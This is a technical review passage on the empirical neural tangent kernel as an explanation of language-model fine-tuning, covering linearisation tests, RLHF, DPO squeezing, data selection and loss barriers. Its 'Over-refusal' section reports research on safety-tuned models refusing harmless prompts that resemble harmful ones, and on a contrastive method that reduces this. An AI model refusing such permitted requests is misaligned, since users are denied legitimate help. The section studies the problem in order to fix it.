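| Task | Pretrained | Linearised | Fine-tuned | Share of gain recovered |
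|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR | 86.2 | 94.0 | 93.7 | 104% |
| SST-2 | 79.0 | 88.6 | 89.3 | 93% |
| SST-5 | 32.6 | 42.9 | 48.5 | 65% |
| QNLI | 51.2 | 60.4 | 74.2 | 40% |
| MNLI | 48.1 | 55.1 | 67.9 | 35% |
| SNLI | 49.8 | 56.9 | 76.9 | 26% |

With 16 examples per class, fine-tuning improved on the pretrained model on both MNLI and SNLI, but the linearised model did worse than the pretrained one (43.6% on MNLI and 47.2% on SNLI). The first-order approximation therefore failed to predict that fine-tuning would help in those runs.

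A run passed the researchers' linearisation test if it recovered at least half of the gain. They say this holds on every task the kernel can solve, meaning that kernel regression reaches at least 90% of fine-tuning's score. Their run-by-run results don't all fit this claim. The kernel solves AG News, but none of the Adam runs pass the test. It also solves QNLI with gradient descent and 64 examples per class, but every run fails the test.

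The test for fixed features measured the relative change in each kernel entry from before to after fine-tuning, then averaged these changes. Features counted as fixed if the average was below 2. This is a very loose limit, because doubling every entry gives an average of only 1, and reversing the sign of every entry gives 2.

With gradient descent and 64 examples per class, the average relative change in the kernel was 0.37 on the second set of film reviews, 0.75 on SNLI and 1.04 on Subj. So the kernel changed less on SNLI, where it predicts fine-tuning badly, than on Subj, where its predictions are good. The average does not distinguish a harmless rescaling of the kernel from a shift in the differences between examples. On TREC the average was 9.63, but the standard deviation over five runs was 13.36. Relative changes can also become very large when the original entries are close to zero.

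The count of eight tasks with kernel behaviour therefore depends heavily on thresholds that the researchers chose by hand. They recommend looking at the underlying numbers instead.

### Learning rate, more data and longer training

On AG News, fine-tuning departed from the kernel's predictions even though the kernel can solve the task, possibly because of the learning rate. Malladi and colleagues chose the rate with the best validation score. They suggest that a very small rate would also have solved the task, with the kernel nearly constant, but that the best run used a larger rate and had more complex dynamics. If so, the departure depends on how the model is trained as well as on the task. They did not test this by rerunning AG News at a smaller rate.

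More data can also widen the gap between fine-tuning and the kernel. On MNLI with a prompt and gradient descent, additional examples helped fine-tuning more than they helped the kernel.

| Examples per class | Training steps | Fine-tuned | Kernel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,536 | 59.2 | 53.0 | 6.2 |
| 64 | 6,144 | 68.7 | 60.4 | 8.3 |
| 512 | 49,152 | 78.4 | 67.4 | 11.0 |

Each run lasted 32 steps per training example, but the best checkpoint was kept, and it may have come earlier. Data and training length increase together, so we can't tell which one matters. The pattern also isn't general, since the gap stayed at about one point on SST-2 and shrank from 24 points to 9 on TREC.

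For larger models, the measurements in the previous section suggest that the kernel's direction can persist through 50 epochs at moderate learning rates, but training diverged at the highest rate. At some rates in between, training may succeed while the kernel changes substantially, as Malladi and colleagues suspect for AG News.

### How far is ordinary fine-tuning from its linearised version?

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues returned to this question in 2025, using the penalty on distance from the pretrained weights. *Explaining and Predicting Fine-Tuning in Large Models via Linearization*, an abstract describing the same approach, states that a linearised approximation does not always capture the fine-tuning of large language models well. The measurements come from the much smaller RoBERTa-base, this time with LoRA.

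For each penalty strength, the experiments measured how far the parameters had moved and how far the fine-tuned model's outputs were from a linearised model's. The tasks were SST-2 and CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical.

| Penalty λ | CoLA: movement | CoLA: output gap | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: movement | SST-2: output gap | SST-2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6 |
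| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3 |

The strongest penalties bring the two models closer, but on SST-2 a penalty of 1 cuts the movement by about 80% and makes the output gap 15% larger. The theory gives only an upper limit on the gap, so lowering that limit does not guarantee a smaller gap. Each value also comes from a single snapshot of training, so some of the irregularity may be noise.

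The remaining differences are substantial. Without a penalty, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions on SST-2 was 0.54, the same as if, for example, one model gave a class a probability of 95% and the other gave it 47.5%. With a penalty of 50, the divergence was still 0.32, equivalent to probabilities of 95% and about 61%. So even a penalty strong enough to reduce accuracy did not make fine-tuning linear in this experiment.

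Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also tried to check that the model is smooth enough for their bounds. They moved the parameters in random directions, up to the largest distance seen in fine-tuning, and found that their estimate of smoothness rose by less than 2%. However, they measured how fast the output changes with the input, while the bounds depend on how fast the output and its gradients change with the parameters. Fine-tuning also does not move the parameters in a random direction. The check therefore does not show whether the gradients stay stable along the path fine-tuning takes.

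A linearised model can still be a good classifier. *LQF Linear Quadratic Fine-Tuning* (2021) adapts the training procedure to linearised image models and reports performance comparable to ordinary fine-tuning. Linearised models are easier to analyse, but similar performance doesn't imply that ordinary fine-tuning follows the same training trajectory.

### Ranking tasks without predicting accuracy

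In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard compared neural networks with their linear approximations on a range of tasks. The approximations could rank certain tasks by how hard they are for the network, even when their accuracy was very different from the network's.

The results of Malladi and colleagues follow the same pattern. Across the 12 tasks that they score by accuracy, kernel and fine-tuning accuracies have a Spearman correlation of 0.87 in the gradient-descent results with 64 examples per class, despite gaps of up to 15 points. Some of this agreement is trivial, because a five-way task is harder than a two-way task for almost any method.

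A small network shows how a change in features can produce such gaps. Let

f(x) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂

The kernel between two inputs x and x′ is then

K(x, x′) = (a₁² + b₁²) x₁x₁′ + (a₂² + b₂²) x₂x₂′

If all four parameters start at 0.5, both features have a weight of 0.5 in the kernel, so the network learns from them equally fast. Suppose the labels depend on the first feature, and training raises a₁ and b₁ to 1. The first feature's weight in the kernel is now 2, four times that of the second. The network now learns faster from the feature that predicts the labels, whereas its linearised version would still learn from both equally fast.

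Changes in the kernel during training help if the first feature the network learns really predicts the label. If that feature only happens to match the labels in a small training set, the network learns the coincidence faster than it would with a fixed kernel. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that kernel changes can help or hurt, depending on the architecture, the task and the amount of data. When networks overfitted, it was mostly because their kernel changed.

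In one example, the network reached 64.7% accuracy, while the model linearised at initialisation reached 92.8%. A model linearised around pretrained parameters reached only 57.8%. A changing kernel therefore does not always outperform a fixed one. The initial kernel can still rank tasks correctly by difficulty because it governs early training, when tasks that match its leading eigenvectors are easy for both the network and its linearised version.

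### Reinforcement learning

Ren and Sutherland's formula for whole replies assumes teacher forcing, so their analysis does not cover reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or its common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), unless they use it. In these methods, the model writes its own replies, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

Tomihari extends the formula to this case. For N prompts, the expected change at position m of an observed reply is

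Δ log π_m(x_o) ≈ −(η/N) Σ_i E[ r_i (A_m K_m1 G_1 + … + A_m K_mL G_L) ]

where r_i is the reward for a reply to prompt i, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and E averages over the replies that the model might write. The kernel and the adaptation matrix enter as before. The reward scales the residual, and a negative reward reverses it.

The main difference from supervised fine-tuning, where the examples can be listed in advance, is that the model now generates the examples used to update it. Each update changes which replies the model will write next, so even with a constant kernel, one could not calculate the whole run without repeatedly sampling from the changing model.

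Tomihari uses the two parts of the kernel to explain why reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs less varied. As described earlier, the representation part of an update favours the updating token in almost any context. In reinforcement learning, the model samples that token itself, usually because the token already had a high probability, so an update on a rewarded reply makes the model more confident.

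This argument applies to one rewarded reply, and the effect can cancel when averaged over the replies the model might sample. Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. When it samples the first, −G is (0.2, −0.2), and when it samples the second, −G is (−0.8, 0.8). The average, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, is zero. If every reply earned the same reward, the expected update would therefore be zero, whatever the kernel. The rise in confidence must come from differences in reward or from random variation in which replies the model samples.

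Pythia-2.8B became more confident during training in Tomihari's experiments. The entropy of the first token, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability, fell throughout. After one epoch, it was 1.52 for training on the high-reward half of the data and 2.44 for the low-reward half. This fits an explanation based on differences in reward.

Tomihari also tracked how far each group of parameters had moved from its starting point, as a share of its total movement by the end of training. The output matrix W completed its movement fastest, but it did not necessarily move furthest, because each group was measured against its own total.

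A change in W directly alters only the gradient part of the kernel, W M Wᵀ, because W doesn't appear in the other part. In the earlier example with the tokens "smell", "odour" and "games", an update on "smell" raised the logit of "odour" by 0.42 through the gradient part, because their rows in W were similar. If training changed the row for "odour" from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1), with M and the residual unchanged, the same update would lower that logit by 0.30 through the gradient part. The representation part would still contribute −0.30.

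In another experiment, Tomihari trained W alone before training the whole model. While the other parameters were frozen, the kernel consisted only of the representation part, and the reward hardly improved. Once all the parameters could change, the reward rose faster at first than in ordinary reinforcement learning. This is consistent with most of the improvement coming from the gradient part. The overall size of W stayed nearly the same, unlike in Tomihari and Sato's supervised experiments, so any benefit from training W first must come from the direction of its rows. Tomihari does not compare the kernel before and after reinforcement learning, and the early movement of W does not by itself show that the kernel's rankings change.

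### Diverging runs with similar kernels

Small differences between training runs can also grow. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) slightly changed the parameters of one of two copies of a network, then trained both on the same data in the same order. For an image classifier trained from scratch, changing a single weight at the start was enough to make the copies reach different solutions. The same small changes had much less effect when made after 0.5% of training.

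A loss barrier is one measure of how far two trained networks have diverged. It is how far the loss rises, along the straight line between their parameters, above a linear interpolation between their two losses. If the kernel were constant along this line, the logits would be linear in the parameters. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so the loss could not rise above the interpolation and there would be no barrier.

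A barrier can still occur under the weaker forms of stability. Consider the network f(x) = abx, trained on the input 1 with a target of 1. Small gradient steps lead from a = b = 0.01 to a = b = 1, and from a = b = −0.01 to a = b = −1. The kernel between two inputs is (a² + b²) times their product, so it changes in scale but not direction during training. Both runs have the same kernel and make the same predictions at every step. But halfway between the two solutions, both parameters are zero, so the output is zero and half the squared error is 0.5, compared with 0 at either solution.

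The networks in this example differ only in the signs of their parameters, but Kwok and colleagues found evidence that the networks they studied differ in function. Reordering one network's hidden units to match the other's did not remove the barriers, and networks with larger barriers also had less similar internal representations. Such differences are possible even when the cosine is high. If two runs each end with a kernel whose cosine with the starting kernel is 0.99, the two final kernels can be 16° apart, a cosine of only 0.96. Small differences in the kernel also add up over thousands of updates.

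Fine-tuning is generally much more stable than training from scratch, but more pretraining does not always make it more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. The 2-million-step checkpoint gave the largest barriers on QNLI and RTE. They found a similar effect when they fine-tuned OLMo, a text-generating model, on mathematics problems. In the BERT runs, the distance between the two copies' parameters had little or no correlation with the barrier, so small parameter movements are again not a reliable indicator of how linear training is.

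QNLI and RTE are also two of the tasks on which Malladi and colleagues found only weak linearisation in RoBERTa. On these tasks, sensitivity to small changes may therefore have the same cause as departures from a fixed kernel. One could test this by computing the kernel in both copies during fine-tuning and checking whether the copies separate when their kernels begin to differ.

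## What has the kernel predicted about fine-tuned models?

Researchers have used the kernel to explain probability curves they had already recorded, to rank candidate training data, and to forecast how a model will change. Explaining a recorded curve is a weak test, because researchers can assume whatever kernel values fit it. A ranking can be useful even if the predicted effect sizes are wrong. Forecasting is the most demanding use, because researchers must make the prediction before training, and the result can contradict it.

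### The curves of supervised fine-tuning

Ren and Sutherland mostly explain training curves after observing them. They attribute the curves from fine-tuning on preferred replies to two effects. Training on one reply pushes up the probability of similar replies by an amount that depends on the kernel and the residual. It also pushes down the probability of every other reply, because the probabilities must sum to one.

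| Reply | Change in probability | Ren and Sutherland's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply | Rose throughout | The model trains on it directly |
| Paraphrases, the less preferred reply, a reply to a test prompt, an unrelated English sentence | Rose slightly, then fell | The kernel is fairly strong, but the upward pull fades as the residual shrinks |
| Scrambled reply, random words | Fell throughout | The kernel is very weak, so the downward push dominates |
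| Preferred reply to another training prompt | Kept rising, but more slowly than the preferred reply | The model also trains on this reply with its own prompt |

The second row includes a sentence unrelated to the prompt, so shared meaning can't explain the early rise. Ren and Sutherland point out that all these replies are at least ordinary English, but they inferred the kernel's strength from the kind of text and did not measure it beforehand. If the unrelated sentence's curve had fallen from the start, they could have said that its kernel was weak. Their explanation also has the problems described earlier: a uniformly shrinking residual cannot reverse a curve, and their own indirect measure suggested a strong influence on scrambled text.

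The last row allows a better comparison, between a preferred reply to another training prompt and a preferred reply to a test prompt. Both are good answers to some other question, and the model never sees either with the tracked prompt. The main difference is that the model trained on the first reply with its own prompt. The first reply kept gaining probability, while the second eventually lost it. Learning a reply to one question therefore makes it more probable as a reply to unrelated questions, as one would expect if the kernel is large between two sequences that share a reply and differ only in the prompt.

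Ren and Sutherland base their hypothesis about hallucination on this result. The curves make it plausible but don't show how often a model answers one question with the reply to another. The average log-probability of these replies stayed far below −100, so the model would almost never produce a typical one in full, though it is more likely to borrow phrases from one. But the measurement uses teacher forcing, so the model may have become more likely to continue such a reply without becoming more likely to begin it. Measuring the change at the first few tokens separately from the change at later ones would settle this.

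### Preference tuning and the squeezing effect

In preference tuning with DPO, each update pushes the probability of a preferred reply up and that of a less preferred reply down. Each reply's residual is the usual one multiplied by β(1 − a), with the sign reversed for the less preferred reply. β is a constant, and a approaches 1 as the model separates the two replies better than it did before DPO, so pairs that DPO has already separated well have little further effect.

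Ren and Sutherland found in their main DPO experiments that even the preferred replies lost probability, as did the less preferred replies and the others they tracked. Rephrasings of preferred replies fell more slowly than rephrasings of less preferred ones, although the model wasn't trained on either set of rephrasings. This difference fits the kernel account because it depends on which replies resemble each other. The general decline needs another explanation, and Ren and Sutherland attribute it to softmax.

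Suppose a step penalises label j of a classifier. The loss is then log π_j, and its gradient with respect to the logits is 1 − π_j for label j and −π_i for every other label i. If the step moves the logits by −s times this gradient, logit j falls by s(1 − π_j) and each other logit rises by sπ_i. The labels that were already most probable get the largest increases. The most probable label other than j must gain probability, because no logit rises by more. For any label i other than j, the first-order change is

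Δ log π_i ≈ s (π_i + π_j − Σ_k π_k²)

where the sum runs over all labels. It is large when the model concentrates its probability on a few labels, and then most labels lose. They lose more if the penalised label was improbable, because π_j then adds little.

The table shows the exact result of a single large step, with s = 1.

| Label | Before | After penalising label 4 | After penalising label 1 |
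|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.023 |

Penalising label 4, which had a probability of only 0.02, raises the probability of label 1 by 0.11, and most of that increase comes from labels 2 and 3. This is called the squeezing effect. Penalising label 1 instead spreads its probability over the other labels.

Ren and Sutherland prove that squeezing occurs even in multiclass logistic regression. In that setting, s is the learning rate times the squared length of the feature vector, and the kernel is a fixed multiple of the identity matrix. Squeezing is therefore not evidence that the eNTK measures similarity well or that it is stable. In a language model, the kernel still affects how far the change spreads to other contexts.

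DPO often uses replies that people or other models wrote in advance. The model being trained may assign these replies low probability, which is when squeezing is strongest. If the model samples the replies itself, the penalised reply is usually more probable. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this partly explains why training on the model's own replies tends to work better.

To find where the probability had gone, they gave the model the actual earlier tokens at every position in each preferred reply and summed the log-probabilities of its top choices for the next token. The sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. By comparison, supervised fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the preferred reply from −130 to −90. For a reply of 100 tokens, the rise under DPO would take the typical probability of the top choice from 0.32 to 0.53. The sum measures how concentrated the model's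 predictions are. The top choices do not form a reply that the model would write, because each one follows the preferred reply's tokens rather than the model's own. Since the preferred reply lost probability over the same eight epochs, the increase must have come from positions where the model's top choice was a different token.

Ren and Sutherland also derived a remedy. If squeezing is worst for improbable replies, making the less preferred replies more probable before DPO should reduce it. They ran supervised fine-tuning on both the preferred and the less preferred replies for two epochs, then applied DPO as usual. ChatGPT and Claude compared this model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned only on the preferred replies before DPO.

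| Epochs of DPO | Win rate, judged by ChatGPT | Win rate, judged by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The new model started slightly behind the other and then overtook it. Its other replies also lost probability more slowly during DPO, as expected. The forecast of this unintuitive result was correct, but it came from the analysis of softmax and did not need any kernel values.

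### Choosing training data

*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* uses the kernel to find general training data that will help in a specialised field with few examples of its own. The method starts with 1.8 million instructions with step-by-step answers and keeps 36,000 whose embeddings (averages of the model's final-layer activations) are close to those of 1,000 examples from the field. It then ranks these candidates by their average kernel value with the field's examples and adds the top 9,000 to the training set.

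The next table gives average scores over eight tasks in medicine, finance, law and psychology. Every model below the first row trained on the 1,000 examples from the field. The lower rows differ only in how the researchers chose the 9,000 extra examples.

| Training data | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 67.9 | 73.5 |
| Field's examples only | 68.7 | 74.4 |
| The same, with ten times as many epochs | 69.5 | – |
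| Extra data: random | 74.3 | 72.9 |
| Extra data: similar embeddings | 74.9 | 75.3 |
| Extra data: similar loss gradients | 73.9 | 76.1 |
| Extra data: similar word sequences (DSIR) | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| Extra data: estimated influence (LESS) | 74.8 | 73.7 |
| Extra data: matching distributions (TSDS) | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| Extra data: kernel | 76.6 | 78.6 |

With kernel selection, Llama gained 8.7 points over the original model, compared with 0.8 from the field's examples alone. Extra training is not the main reason, because the run with ten times as many epochs had a similar number of updates. But random data provides 6.4 of the 8.7 points, and the kernel adds the other 2.3. Kernel selection beat the best rival method by 1.7 points on Llama and by only 0.9 on Qwen, where random data did not help. The best rival on Qwen was DSIR, which uses no gradients.

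A further experiment on Llama isolates the kernel's contribution by varying the number of candidates the kernel is used to select from. The averages cover four of the eight tasks.

| How the researchers chose the 9,000 examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 78.9 |
| By embedding only | 79.3 |
| By kernel, from 18,000 candidates | 80.6 |
| By kernel, from 36,000 candidates | 81.6 |
| By kernel, from 144,000 candidates | 82.0 |
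| By kernel, from all 1.8 million | 82.5 |

Results improve as the selection depends more on the kernel, which is good evidence that the score contains useful information that embeddings lack.

It is less clear why the score works. It leaves out the residuals, which the inner product of loss gradients includes, yet it beat selection by loss gradients by 2.7 points for Llama and 2.5 for Qwen. This may be because residuals change quickly during training, so a score without them may describe more of the run. The earlier objection to summing the logits also applies here. The results therefore support using the score to rank data, but they don't confirm that it works by predicting changes in the model's answers.

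The score also depends on the form of the answers. In early trials, the field's examples contained only final answers, and the method tended to select data with extremely short or uninformative answers. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini write out the reasoning for the field's examples, and all the selection methods used these longer versions. This problem is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that gradient similarity often reflects answer format.

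### Forecasting accuracy from the initial kernel

The same paper repeats Malladi and colleagues' comparison of kernel regression with fine-tuning, using Llama3-8B-Instruct and 1,000 examples from each field. In all three fields, kernel regression reaches at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, which is again the threshold for success. The last column gives the original model's average on the same tasks.

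| Field | Fine-tuned | Kernel regression | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 77.3 | 71.6 | 72.5 |
| Law | 52.4 | 54.5 | 58.9 |
| Psychology | 85.1 | 88.4 | 78.8 |

These results are weaker evidence for a constant kernel than the 90% figure suggests. In finance, kernel regression passes the 90% test but does slightly worse than the original model, so it does not reproduce the gain from fine-tuning. In law, both fine-tuning and kernel regression do worse than the original. Both methods improve on the original only in psychology. The fine-tuned model also writes out its reasoning before answering, while kernel regression only picks a label. The researchers left out the medical tasks because their answer options change from question to question.

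Rahimi Afzal and colleagues instead try to forecast the performance of LoRA from the kernel's eigenvalues. Before training, they compute the kernel for 32 training examples and take its condition number:

κ = (λ_max + σ) / (λ_min + σ)

Here λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues, and σ is a small constant, 0.0001. If κ is high, training fits some patterns much faster than others, so they expect a worse result. On Yelp, a set of customer reviews, the calculation took about four minutes, compared with nearly 13 hours for fine-tuning.

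They tested this on RoBERTa-base with four ways of choosing which attention weights to train. The table shows two of them.

| Task | κ, queries and values in layers 0 and 11 | Accuracy | κ, keys in layers 0, 5 and 11 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (grammar) | 9,490 | 73.15 | 2,320 | 73.25 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 6,413 | 82.79 | 451 | 83.60 |
| Yelp (customer reviews) | 4,167 | 88.24 | 39 | 88.23 |
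| IMDb (film reviews) | 5,899 | 89.50 | 10 | 89.49 |

For a fixed choice of weights, tasks with a higher condition number usually have lower accuracy. This holds across all four tasks for three of the four choices of weights, and for the other (the left-hand one above) only Yelp and IMDb are out of order. But this is a small test, with only four tasks, three of them about the sentiment of reviews. With the text generator OPT-125M, IMDb had a lower condition number than Yelp (210 against 310) but much lower accuracy (70.0% against 82.1%).

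The forecast is much less useful for deciding which weights to train. On IMDb, the condition number κ differs by a factor of about 600 between the two choices in the table, but their accuracies differ by only 0.01 points. On SST-2, κ ranks all four choices correctly, although their accuracies are within one point of each other. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues argue that condition numbers should not be compared across different kinds and numbers of weights with σ fixed, and they leave adjusting σ to future work.

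Their theorem doesn't explain the pattern across tasks either. It bounds the training error of kernel regression:

(σ‖Y‖ / (σ + λ_max))² ≤ error ≤ (σ‖Y‖ / (σ + λ_min))²

where ‖Y‖ is the length of the list of targets. In their experiments, λ_min was almost always close to zero, so κ mostly reflects λ_max, and the upper limit is close to ‖Y‖² for every task. Raising λ_max then only lowers the lower limit. By the theorem, a high condition number therefore allows a lower training error, while in the experiments it goes with a higher one. The correlation may be real, but it does not follow from the bound.

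### Over-refusal

Safety tuning teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but it often makes the model refuse harmless ones that look similar, such as "How to kill a python process". *Discern Truth from Falsehood* attributes this to the kernel. If the kernel between a harmful prompt and a similar-looking harmless one is large, an update that teaches the model to refuse the harmful prompt also raises the probability of refusing the harmless one.

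The researchers tracked the kernel's norm during safety tuning, using 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that look harmful, and 25 ordinary prompts. The norm between the harmful and the harmful-looking prompts was high from the start and stayed fairly steady. This suggests that reducing that norm before safety tuning should reduce over-refusal.

They did this with a contrastive stage, which trains the model to give harmful prompts and harmless prompts that look harmful different activations in a middle layer, while the layers after it stay frozen. This stage used 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmful-looking ones from XSTest, a test of over-refusal. The kernel between the two groups fell substantially, and the researchers then applied ordinary safety tuning. OR-Bench, in the table below, is a fairer test than XSTest because its 1,319 harmful-looking prompts are separate from those used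 in training.

| Model | OR-Bench prompts answered: ordinary tuning | OR-Bench prompts answered: contrastive stage first | Safe replies to harmful prompts: ordinary tuning | Safe replies to harmful prompts: contrastive stage first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 83% | 72% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 71% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% | 85% | 93% | 91% |

Adding the harmful-looking prompts to the ordinary training data helped much less, with 69%, 53% and 59% on OR-Bench. The contrastive stage has some drawbacks, such as lowering Llama's accuracy on a set of science questions from 56% to 51%.

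This is the closest application in this section to a forecast based on the kernel, because the researchers changed the kernel and the behaviour changed in the expected direction. However, the contrastive stage also changed the activations, and a clearer distinction between the prompts could reduce over-refusal by itself. One rival method that edits the activations directly did equally well on OR-Bench with Qwen2.5-7B (71%), though its replies were of lower quality. The researchers also prove an upper bound on the kernel that falls as the activations become less similar. The proof is simplest when the later layers are frozen, as they are in the contrastive stage.

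Their scaling of the kernel adds another uncertainty. They divide the norm for each pair by the observed prompt's norm with itself, so a prompt with short gradients can score highly with many others. This might help explain the odd result that harmful-looking prompts scored higher with ordinary prompts than ordinary prompts did with each other. A stronger test would measure each prompt's kernel with the harmful training prompts before safety tuning, then check whether prompts with higher values become more likely to be refused.

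### Is influence symmetric?

The kernel also makes a sharp prediction that requires no judgement about which examples are similar. Swapping two examples transposes the kernel, but the first-order effect on the loss is symmetric:

ΔL(x_o) ≈ −η G(x_o)ᵀ K(x_o, x_u) G(x_u)

Swapping x_o and x_u leaves the right side unchanged. If a step on the first example lowers the loss on the second by 0.01, a step on the second should therefore lower the loss on the first by the same amount. This holds even if one example is a long question and the other a short statement.

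The prediction applies only if both steps start from the same parameters and use plain gradient descent with the same small learning rate, and if each example's loss is measured on its own label. In the earlier three-class example, if the label of x_o is class 2, a step on either example raises the loss on the other by about 0.015. But the probabilities of the correct labels fall by different amounts, 0.009 on x_o and 0.003 on x_u, because they started at 0.6 and 0.2. An experiment that compares probabilities or accuracies can therefore find an asymmetry that does not contradict the prediction.

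Longer training can also break the symmetry, even with a constant kernel. An example with large gradients reaches its target in fewer steps, so its residual shrinks sooner and training on it affects the other example for fewer steps. Ren and Sutherland's grid of accumulated influence shows how training on each type of reply affects every other type. It can't be used to test the symmetry, because each cell combines thousands of updates on many prompts. The kernel values in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* can't be used either, because dividing by the observed prompt's own norm makes them asymmetric by construction.

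When two examples affect each other unequally, a direct test would show whether the asymmetry comes from the optimiser or from steps too large for the first-order formula. The test would take one step on each example, restoring the model in between, and then repeat both steps at half the learning rate. Under plain gradient descent, the effects should roughly halve, while the difference between them should fall to about a quarter, because it comes only from the terms the first-order formula omits. Under Adam, influence can be asymmetric even for very small steps, as with the sign-based kernel, so the difference would only halve.
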